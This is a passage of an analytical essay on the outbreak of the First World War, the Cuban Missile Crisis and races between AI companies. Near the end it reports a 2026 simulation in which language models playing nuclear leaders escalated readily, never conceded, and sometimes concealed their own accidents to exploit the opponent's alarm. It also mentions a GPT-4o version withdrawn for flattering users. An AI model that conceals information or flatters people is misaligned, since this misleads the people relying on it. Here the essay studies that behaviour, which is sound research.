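Of these accounts, Levy's most supports the structural reading. But his conclusion depends on how he ranks the governments' preferences, which he inferred partly from what they did. Preferring local war to a negotiated settlement was also a choice, and another foreign minister in Vienna might have ranked the outcomes differently. Levy's account also suggests a remedy other than changing the timetables, since better information about Britain could have kept the peace without altering anyone's aims.

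### Better now than later

Dale Copeland thinks Levy's account is too lenient on Germany's leaders. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that they wanted a great-power war, not only a local one, because they expected Russia to overtake Germany. On his reading, Bethmann Hollweg managed the crisis skilfully, and his late appeals to Vienna were part of an effort to make Russia look like the aggressor.

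In his diary entry for 1 August, Admiral Müller wrote that the government had succeeded very well in making Germany appear to be the side under attack. This fits well with the view that Germany wanted war, but a government that had accepted war reluctantly would also have wanted someone else to take the blame. The Kaiser's delight that afternoon, when he thought that France and Britain would stay out, is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to fight France.

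If Copeland is right, intent and structure both explain the war. German leaders chose to fight because they foresaw a shift in power that would have worried anyone in their position. That would make 1914 a clear case of the commitment problem and a strong precedent for the fear that a lagging country might attack a rival's AI program.

In "Better Now Than Later" (2014), Jack Snyder argued that *all* the continental great powers thought 1914 was a good year to fight and that their prospects would worsen if they waited. This should not happen if everyone is measuring the same thing. If Germany's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, its enemies' chance rises from 50% to 60%, so they ought to be happy to wait.

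Snyder thought that Fearon's main explanations for war could not account for this. He suggested that governments judged power in several ways at once and worried most about whatever was getting worse for them. French leaders, for example, knew that their new law keeping conscripts in uniform for three years was unpopular and might not last, and that Russia was most likely to fight if the quarrel started in the Balkans. Governments tried to stop their decline by coercing others, leaving one another to choose between war now and war later. Snyder saw a culture of militarism and nationalism behind this behavior.

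Levy questioned Snyder's account in an exchange of letters called "Everyone's Favored Year for War – or Not?" (2015). The account's obvious weak point is Russia, whose enlarged army would not be ready until 1917. Russia therefore had a strong reason to put off a war, whatever it feared losing in the Balkans. If Germany and Austria-Hungary were the only powers that thought time was against them, the paradox disappears and the war was an ordinary preventive one.

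### The crises that ended without a general war

Any explanation of 1914 should also be able to explain why war did not come earlier.

| Crisis | How it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–6 | Germany challenged France's plans to control Morocco | A conference mostly favored France, and Austria-Hungary was the only great power to support Germany |
| 1908–9 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia | Russia gave way to a blunt German demand |
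| 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco | Germany accepted land in central Africa and let France have Morocco |
| 1912–13 | Balkan states seized most of the Ottoman Empire's land in Europe | Ambassadors in London agreed to create Albania, which kept Serbia from the sea |

If each of these crises had had a 50% chance of ending in general war, Europe would have had only about a 6% chance of getting through all four. At 20% each, it would have had a 41% chance. The record therefore makes it hard to believe that structure made war probable in any particular crisis. The cumulative danger could still have been serious, because a 20% chance in each crisis gives a 67% chance of war by the fifth.

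The year 1905 is awkward for historians who stress German intent or German fear. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany would never have a better chance to fight France alone, yet its leaders did not go to war. Fischer's defenders can correctly reply that German anxieties grew sharply after 1911, but this means that a favorable opportunity was not enough to cause a war.

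The objection to Taylor's timetables applies to alliances and arms too. McMeekin points out that both were already in place during the earlier crises, and that Austria-Hungary had wanted to weaken Serbia for years.

One important difference is that Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1913 and encouraged it in 1914, which looks like a choice. But the earlier crises had also changed the situation. Russia's leaders had backed down in 1909 and feared that they could not do so again. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia obeyed. Austria-Hungary's leaders could conclude that ultimatums worked and conferences did not. The calculation above is therefore too simple, because it treats the crises as independent.

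The German historian Holger Afflerbach, by contrast, argues in *An Improbable War?* (2007), which he edited with the British historian David Stevenson, that Europeans before 1914 generally did not expect a great war. In his account, leaders had settled so many crises that they became careless, confident they could settle the next one. In July 1914 the Kaiser was cruising off Norway and Moltke was at a spa, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because Berlin and Vienna wanted to look calm while they prepared the ultimatum. Still, if Afflerbach is right, a long record of near misses can make a crisis more dangerous.

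Richard Ned Lebow, an American political scientist, makes the strongest argument for accident. In his contribution to Goertz and Levy's book and in other work, he traces the war to three chains of events that developed largely independently and happened to come together in 1914: Germany's fear of Russia, Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbia, and Russia's fear of losing its position in the Balkans. He sees the murders as a cause of the war, not just a pretext, because they angered two emperors who might otherwise have hesitated and removed Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed war with Serbia when Conrad demanded it.

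Lebow adds that if Europe had avoided war in 1914, within about three years Germany would have been too weak to fight on two fronts and would have had to give up the idea of a two-front war. Levy answers that German leaders understood this and would have found another pretext while they still had time. Their conduct in 1905 gives Lebow some support, but Moltke and others were far more worried about Russia by 1914.

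The disagreement affects how well 1914 fits the avalanche analogy in the 2019 essay. Levy thinks the slope was so steep that something would soon have set off the snow. Lebow thinks it was steep for only a few years, and that the danger might have passed if the summer had been quiet. If Lebow is right, 1914 is poor evidence that structure makes disasters likely. It is equally poor evidence that wicked people cause them, because nobody could have planned the coincidence.

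### Using 1914 as a warning

Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014), quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that the war left enough data to support any theory strategists already hold. Writers who use the war to predict another one are most at risk of finding support for what they already believe.

In *The Coming Storm* (2026), the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad compares today's multipolar world to the decades before 1914, with China in the place of Germany and the United States in the place of Britain. He thinks Taiwan combines the dangers of Alsace, Bosnia and Belgium. He argues that the great powers feared war before 1914 and made offensive plans for it, and that those plans defeated their diplomats' attempts to deter and reassure. He expects AI to add to the pressure on leaders, because faster analysis and targeting will leave them less time to decide.

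Westad doesn't think war was inevitable then or is inevitable now, which fits the historians' consensus. But Elizabeth Samet, who teaches English at West Point, noticed an inconsistency in the book when she reviewed it for *Foreign Affairs*. Kritik Bakış republished her essay as *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026). In some places Westad describes people who expect a great war, and in others people who think it very unlikely. Historians make both claims about Europe before 1914 too, and the difference matters because people may strike early if they expect war but take careless risks if they don't.

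An essay in UnHerd (2025) rejects comparisons with both world wars. It argues that no great power now has plans for conquest like those of Germany or Japan, and that countries build trade blocs through diplomacy. It also argues that satellites have made large surprise attacks impossible and that drones and missiles have made mass armies obsolete. The point about conquest is largely fair, although the German annexation program it cites dates from after the war began. The military points are weaker, since Ukraine surprised Russia when it invaded the Kursk region in August 2024, and both countries have fielded hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

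The essay also barely covers the mechanisms that theorists take from 1914. A government can fear decline or misjudge a third country's intentions without wanting an empire. Nuclear weapons are the difference that most affects those mechanisms. They make the worst outcome far worse and far easier to foresee. In the example of Germany's choice, changing the value of a world war from −10 to −100 would lower the acceptable chance of British intervention from 25% to about 3%.

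The historian Ernest May thought policymakers should use analogies to find criteria for a decision, not to make it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and Richard Neustadt advised listing the differences between past and present as well as the similarities. May's cautionary example was Vietnam, where American officials who saw Ho Chi Minh as another Hitler thought any compromise would repeat the appeasement of 1938.

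The belief that war is inevitable can mislead leaders in the same way. At the meeting of December 1912, Moltke wanted war soon because he believed it was unavoidable. A country that is growing weaker relative to its rivals has good reason to fight early if war is certain, but it may do better to wait, as Germany did in 1905, if there is a fair chance that war will never come.

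## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the role of organizations and leaders

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had several of the features that theorists blame for the war of 1914. The United States had a military reason to attack early and little time to do it, and neither it nor the Soviet Union could be sure what the other would do next. But the crisis ended after 13 days without a war, and anyone who thinks situations push leaders into wars has to explain why.

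An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. The missiles could reach Washington, and some would soon be ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, wanted a large surprise air strike. But the general who would have led it told Kennedy on 21 October that it would destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. If there were 40, at least four would survive, each able to destroy a city.

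The next day, Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

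### One crisis explained three ways

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the crisis, first in "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis" (1969) and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that showed only the moves. They would assume that one player was choosing them. But the pieces might belong to a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players might be bargaining over every move.

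| Model | What a government's action is | Why the Americans chose a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | A choice that serves the country's aims | It was firm but limited, and it left the next move to Khrushchev |
| Organizational process | The output of organizations following standard routines | The armed forces had no small, reliable air strike ready to offer |
| Governmental politics | The result of bargaining among officials | Robert McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen won the argument with those who wanted a strike |

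The rational-actor model works well for much of the crisis. A blockade let Khrushchev avoid a clash by stopping his ships. Any fight would take place in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger. The blockade also left Kennedy free to attack later.

The *organizational process model* starts from the fact that thousands of people can act together only if they have practiced. Allison compared this to a football team, whose quarterback calls plays that everyone already knows. A president likewise chooses among plans that his organizations have prepared, and can change them only slightly at short notice. An organization's past behavior is therefore usually the best guide to what it will do next.

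Allison used organizational routines to explain Soviet actions that made little sense as strategy. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but its crews built the sites in the same pattern as at home, which American analysts recognized, and did little to hide them until Kennedy announced their discovery. Allison suggested that the crews were following their usual procedures, which had never required them to hide sites in the Soviet Union from spy planes.

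Allison found similar habits in the American armed forces. The Air Force had classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, which made a limited strike look unreliable because the missiles might be moved before it. Civilian analysts later found that moving them would take several days. The Navy had its own procedures for a blockade. In Allison's account, when Defense Secretary McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how his ships would stop the first Soviet vessel, Anderson held up the Navy's regulations and said it was all in there.

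The clearest example came on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis. A U-2 on a routine flight from Alaska to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to protect it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The Air Force had scheduled the flight and nobody had thought to cancel it. Neither government stood to gain from it, so incentives can't explain the incident.

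### How well the models have held up

Some of Allison's evidence has turned out to be wrong. He believed that the Navy had quietly ignored Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, which would have given Khrushchev more time. But Dan Caldwell, in a 1978 research note, and Joseph Bouchard, in *Command in Crisis* (1991), went through the Navy's records and found that it had followed its orders. The famous confrontation at the line was also largely a myth. Michael Dobbs's *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) found that the leading Soviet missile ship was hundreds of miles away and had already turned back.

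Allison also wrote that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey before the crisis and was angry to find them still there. The historian Barton Bernstein showed in 1980 that Kennedy had asked in August 1962 what could be done about them, but had not ordered their removal. Accounts of the Soviet side have also changed a little. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, recalled that officers sent to inspect Cuba had reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. This was a bad judgment, though routine may also have played a part afterwards.

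Stephen Krasner made a more basic objection in "Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)" (1972). He pointed out that a president appoints most of the senior officials who advise him, decides whose advice counts and can override any routine he cares enough about. He also thought the theory was dangerous in a democracy, because it implies that voters can't hold leaders responsible for what the bureaucracy does. Politicians who said after 1918 that Europe had slid into war were making the same excuse.

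Krasner is right about matters that reach the president, as Kennedy showed several times. On 22 October he asked for a new order telling the Jupiter crews not to fire without his authority, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. The Joint Chiefs objected that a new order would undermine their standing instructions, but Kennedy insisted. But a president can override only the routines he knows about, and Kennedy didn't hear about the lost U-2's routine flight until the plane was already in trouble.

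Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's models instead of the facts. They praise his work on routines but reject his step from simple rules to predictable behavior. Chess has few rules, yet no one could ever play all its possible games. They also give an arithmetical example, which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by 3.7, and repeats the process with each result. Starting from 0.4, this produces 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the sequence never settles down. Organizations that follow simple rules can therefore surprise their own leaders, especially when they meet other organizations doing the same. This weakens Allison's method of prediction but strengthens his warning about routines.

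Their other main complaint is that Allison's rational actor chooses as if the other government would not respond. They suggest models such as the game of chicken, in which each side can press on or give way, and numbers represent how good each outcome is for the side deciding.

| | The rival gives way | The rival presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 0 | −3 |
| **Press** | 8 | −10 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival will press, pressing is worth 8 − 18*p* and giving way is worth −3*p*, so pressing is better only when *p* is below about 53%. A leader in chicken who expects the rival to press should therefore give way, whereas a leader in a crisis where whoever strikes first does much better should attack when the chance of being attacked is high. Fear makes that kind of crisis more dangerous and chicken safer, provided that each side has some idea of how determined the other is. If both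 sides underestimate the other's determination and put *p* at 40%, both press and both lose 10.

Allison wrote the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999) with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had helped publish Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings. They completely rewrote the book, according to a description reproduced on BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. According to the site, the methodologist Robert Yin presents the study as a model of generalizing from one case, because its lessons may apply to other confrontations between superpowers.

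### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

Kennedy had read and admired Barbara Tuchman's account of how railway schedules drew Europe into war. The best-known evidence that it restrained him comes from *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Robert recalls his brother saying that he would not follow a course that would let somebody write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*.

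The memoir is not a reliable record. Sorensen edited it after Robert Kennedy's assassination, and he admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit promise about the missiles in Turkey. The remark was private, so the recordings can't confirm it. They show that on 16 October President Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites, although he had very probably read Tuchman by then.

On the recordings, Kennedy argues mostly about Berlin, the allies and how a war would look if he could have avoided it by giving up some missiles in Turkey that had little military use. On 27 October a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to attack any site that did this, but he decided to wait.

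Tuchman's book may have made Kennedy more alert to orders that could set off others, and his insistence over the Jupiters is consistent with this. But the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 had already taught him to distrust confident military advice. If the book helped, it did so even though it understated how much control the leaders of 1914 had.

Time probably mattered more. The White House kept the discovery secret for six days, long enough for Kennedy to change his mind. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

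### Leaders, routines and luck

The crisis is a counterexample to the claim that pressure to strike first makes war inevitable. Kennedy waited, although his military advisers agreed that he should attack and he could see that waiting would let more missiles become ready. Khrushchev also withdrew missiles on which he had staked his prestige.

But structural conditions also favored peace. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and an attack would have destroyed most of the Soviet force. Kennedy could not be sure of destroying all of it, though, and a few surviving missiles would have made victory worthless. The crisis therefore resembled chicken more than the gunfight Wohlstetter had feared. If the Air Force could have guaranteed complete success, Kennedy's first inclination might have prevailed.

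The case of the submarine B-59 suggests that neither leaders nor structure fully explains the outcome. On 27 October, American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to try to force the submarine to the surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the description seems not to have reached the crew. The air inside was stifling, the batteries were almost empty, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that he had a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said that Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

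The surviving accounts differ, including on whether the most dangerous moment came before or after the submarine surfaced, and it is unclear how close Savitsky came to firing. Still, Arkhipov could intervene only because he happened to be travelling on that submarine, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about any of it.

The peaceful ending can't establish how dangerous the crisis was. Suppose the chance that a crisis like this leads to war is 5% under one theory and 40% under another. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should put only about 61% on the first after seeing peace. Robert Yin's argument for generalizing from the crisis works better for mechanisms than for probabilities. One case can prove that a routine flight may nearly start a fight between superpowers, but it can't show how often that happens.

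### Automated advice as a routine

Armed forces already use AI in ways that resemble Allison's routines. Ferguson quotes press reports that a targeting platform called Maven worked with Anthropic's Claude model in the American war against Iran in 2026. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, or about one every three minutes. Ferguson thinks such reports exaggerate what AI contributed. But no president or defense secretary could examine targets one by one at that rate, with or without AI. They can decide only whether to start the process, what limits to set and when to stop it.

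AI could also give leaders advice too soon. If Kennedy had received a finished air-strike plan from an AI system on 16 October, he would have had it when he was most inclined to use it. He might equally have learned from a good system that day that a strike would miss some of the missiles, or that the supposedly mobile ones would take days to move. The outcome depends partly on what officials ask the system and on whether they treat its first answer as a draft.

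As Rendall and colleagues report, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued in 2018 that an AI system built to assume that opponents are rational actors might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. An analyst who assumed that Moscow planned everything would have read the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba as Khrushchev's deliberate answer to the blockade, but officers in Cuba made the decision themselves.

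Governments may even want a process that they can't stop. Research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in Payne's later work, suggests that nuclear threats are more believable when automated systems back them, because people have less power to call them off. Rendall and colleagues point to the "dead hand", a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. They think automation might appeal most to states that are losing ground. Russia's chief of staff had the same wish in 1914, when he talked about smashing his telephone so that nobody could call to reverse the mobilization.

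### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how current AI systems behave under this kind of pressure. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958–62. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

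On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. They picked from 30 actions, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

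At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated smaller nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them.

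GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario had a deadline. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 was the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was all-out nuclear war.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level reached | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

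A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended scenarios would have thought it extremely cautious, so Payne warns that safety tests have to vary the time available. In another scenario, about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini were soon threatening all-out strikes. Payne takes this as evidence that the players' character matters more than their situation. But a deadline is part of the situation, and it made GPT-5.2, the most restrained of the three models, one of the most aggressive.

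The scoring rules weaken some of the other findings. On each turn, territory went to the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose ground, so the models' refusal to concede may reflect the game's rules as much as the models themselves. Only a simultaneous all-out attack by both sides counted as mutual destruction, so a state that launched one alone could win outright. Kennedy, in contrast, expected the Soviet Union to retaliate.

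Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that newer models may behave differently, and that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario. No people played the same game, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found the models significantly more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

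Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about the lost U-2 and explained how Soviet forces might have misread it. In Payne's games, by contrast, models sometimes kept quiet about their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent's mistaken alarm could be useful to them. A system that advised a government to do this in a real crisis might be right about the advantage and still make war more likely.

### Cuba and Taiwan

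Ferguson fears that China might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories. He calls this scenario the "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis", compares it with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and thinks it is much closer than most experts assume.

The comparison puts the United States in Khrushchev's position. Kennedy's blockade worked partly because it was in waters the US Navy controlled and left the Soviets to decide whether to use force. Chinese customs control over Taiwan's imports would have both advantages.

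A settlement might also be harder to reach than in 1962. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles and Kennedy could give up the Jupiters in return, but Taiwan's chip factories can't be removed in the same way. The nearest American equivalent of the Jupiters may be the controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington could relax without abandoning Taiwan. But Kennedy needed his concession to stay secret, and China's chip buyers would notice at once if the controls changed.

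## Does the security dilemma apply to AI companies?

Jervis, Schelling and Fearon wrote about governments with armies, but private companies build the most advanced AI. People often describe competition between these companies in the same terms, as a race that nobody wants but nobody can leave. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Security dilemmas depend on several conditions, and some of these conditions fit AI companies much better than others do.

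Unlike states, which have no authority above them, OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to courts, regulators and Congress. But an authority restrains competitors only if it acts, and the American government chose not to limit how fast companies build AI. Ferguson notes that the framework the White House published in March 2026 told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests models, had a budget of $10 million, which according to Ferguson is less than one senior researcher earns at a top company. In June President Trump signed an order asking some developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block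 dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

AI companies are subject to governments that could intervene even if they haven't yet, whereas the United States and China have no authority above them. For example, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and federal regulators could act if it failed.

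Companies also have less reason than states to fear for their survival. A company that falls behind can sell itself, change its business or close, and its employees can find work with the winner. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before. Nor can companies disarm one another with a first strike. A company with a better model takes its rival's customers, but the rival can still train the next one. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack therefore has no close counterpart among AI companies. The exception would be a company that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because everybody would then have to live under the winner.

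### Safety measures that alarm competitors

Most precautions threaten nobody. If Anthropic guards its model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) more carefully, OpenAI is no worse off. But rivals may see other protective steps as attacks. Ferguson calls Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations, a threat to every competitor because it showed the largest users of AI how powerful Anthropic's model was. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, treats Amodei's proposals for regulation as a way to crush the competition. A sincere safety proposal can look the same as a self-serving one, just as defensive weapons can look the same as offensive ones in Jervis's account.

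The founding of the companies is probably the closest parallel to Jervis's spiral. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. In 2021 people who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic. Both groups wanted to make AI development safer, but each added a strong competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

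In Jervis's security dilemma, states can't tell whether a rival wants safety or conquest. Companies have less doubt about their rivals' motives, since they all want customers, researchers and investors, but it is harder for them to see how careful a rival is or when it will begin its next training run. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. But companies can make some statements more believable than governments can. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that something in the schedule changed.

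Courts also enforce promises between companies, which should solve the commitment problem except that antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models, a prosecutor might call it collusion to restrict supply. A writer for Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. States struggle to make binding agreements because no higher authority can enforce them, whereas companies may struggle partly because a higher authority restricts what they can agree to. Congress reduced the antitrust risk for joint research ventures in 1984, and it could do the same for agreements on safety.

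### A race in which precautions cost speed

Companies therefore look more like competitors for a prize than like frightened states. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled such a competition at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, nobody fears an attack or doubts what the others want:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *µ*.
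- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

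Suppose there are five teams (*n* = 5), *µ* is 2 and enmity (*e*) is 1. Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. If all five take full precautions, each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance by half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected utility. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only in the fifth of cases in which the team wins, so it subtracts 0.002. The team therefore cuts its safety, and so do the others. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, until further cuts no longer raise a team's expected utility. This happens when safety is *µ*/(*en*), which is 0.4 here, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

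More trust would solve a trust dilemma but not this problem, because a team would cut precautions even if it knew the other four were taking all of them.

With *µ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
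| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Information also affects the danger. Teams that know only their own capability can make up for weakness by taking risks. When every team knows every other team's capability, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to none. To keep the runner-up from trying, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which is its lead divided by the enmity. The leader still wins, but with a 70% risk of disaster.

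Both results have exceptions. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. If *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk with two teams is lower when both capabilities are public (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%).

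In the model, openness about progress often makes developers more reckless, which complicates Sarah Kreps's hope that it would make governments safer. But the model covers only information about capability. Its teams can't observe and respond to one another's precautions, although inspectors could make this possible in practice. The model also assumes that the race ends once somebody wins and that precautions always slow a team down. Either assumption could be wrong for AI companies.

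### Why companies might hold back

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI, questioned whether AI competition has a finish line in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They thought companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Latecomers can also learn from a pioneer's research and wait until they know more about the market and the rules, so being first may be worth little. The paper covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

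Companies in other industries make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. All of these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and it is often unclear who is liable. AI can also harm people who never bought the product, as cars can. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. A company that doesn't pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it.

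Companies may still prefer an industry in which everyone is careful. The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race.

| Factor | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each side thinks the other is more likely to hold back |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more than 4 |
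| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth more than 0 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less than 3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less than 2 |

If mutual restraint were worth 5, for example, each side would need to be only 50% sure that the other would show restraint, instead of 67%. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested that companies could work towards such changes through joint safety research and by opening more of their development to oversight. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could lead them to care only about profit.

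Six years later, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage concluded that competition was already weakening precautions. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all relax their safeguards if other companies did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the speed. But if they explained all of it, he argues, companies would fix more of the known problems before release, and OpenAI would not have had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This evidence is suggestive, but a few public failures can't show whether safety was getting worse overall, because companies were also releasing more models to more people.

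### What the companies did in 2026

If the companies were in a security dilemma, they would slow down once they trusted each other to do the same. If they are racing for a prize, trust would not be enough. They would be careful only when they had a comfortable lead, unless a rule bound all of them.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the prize model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. By June Anthropic had said it would slow down if every rival did, which sounds like the trust model. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. Its rivals have never all slowed down, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would keep this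 pledge.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. Competitors make this kind of request when each would accept a limit that also bound the others and some authority could impose it. Governments in an arms race have no such authority to ask. But the statement is only weak evidence of what the companies would accept, because it didn't commit any of them to do anything.

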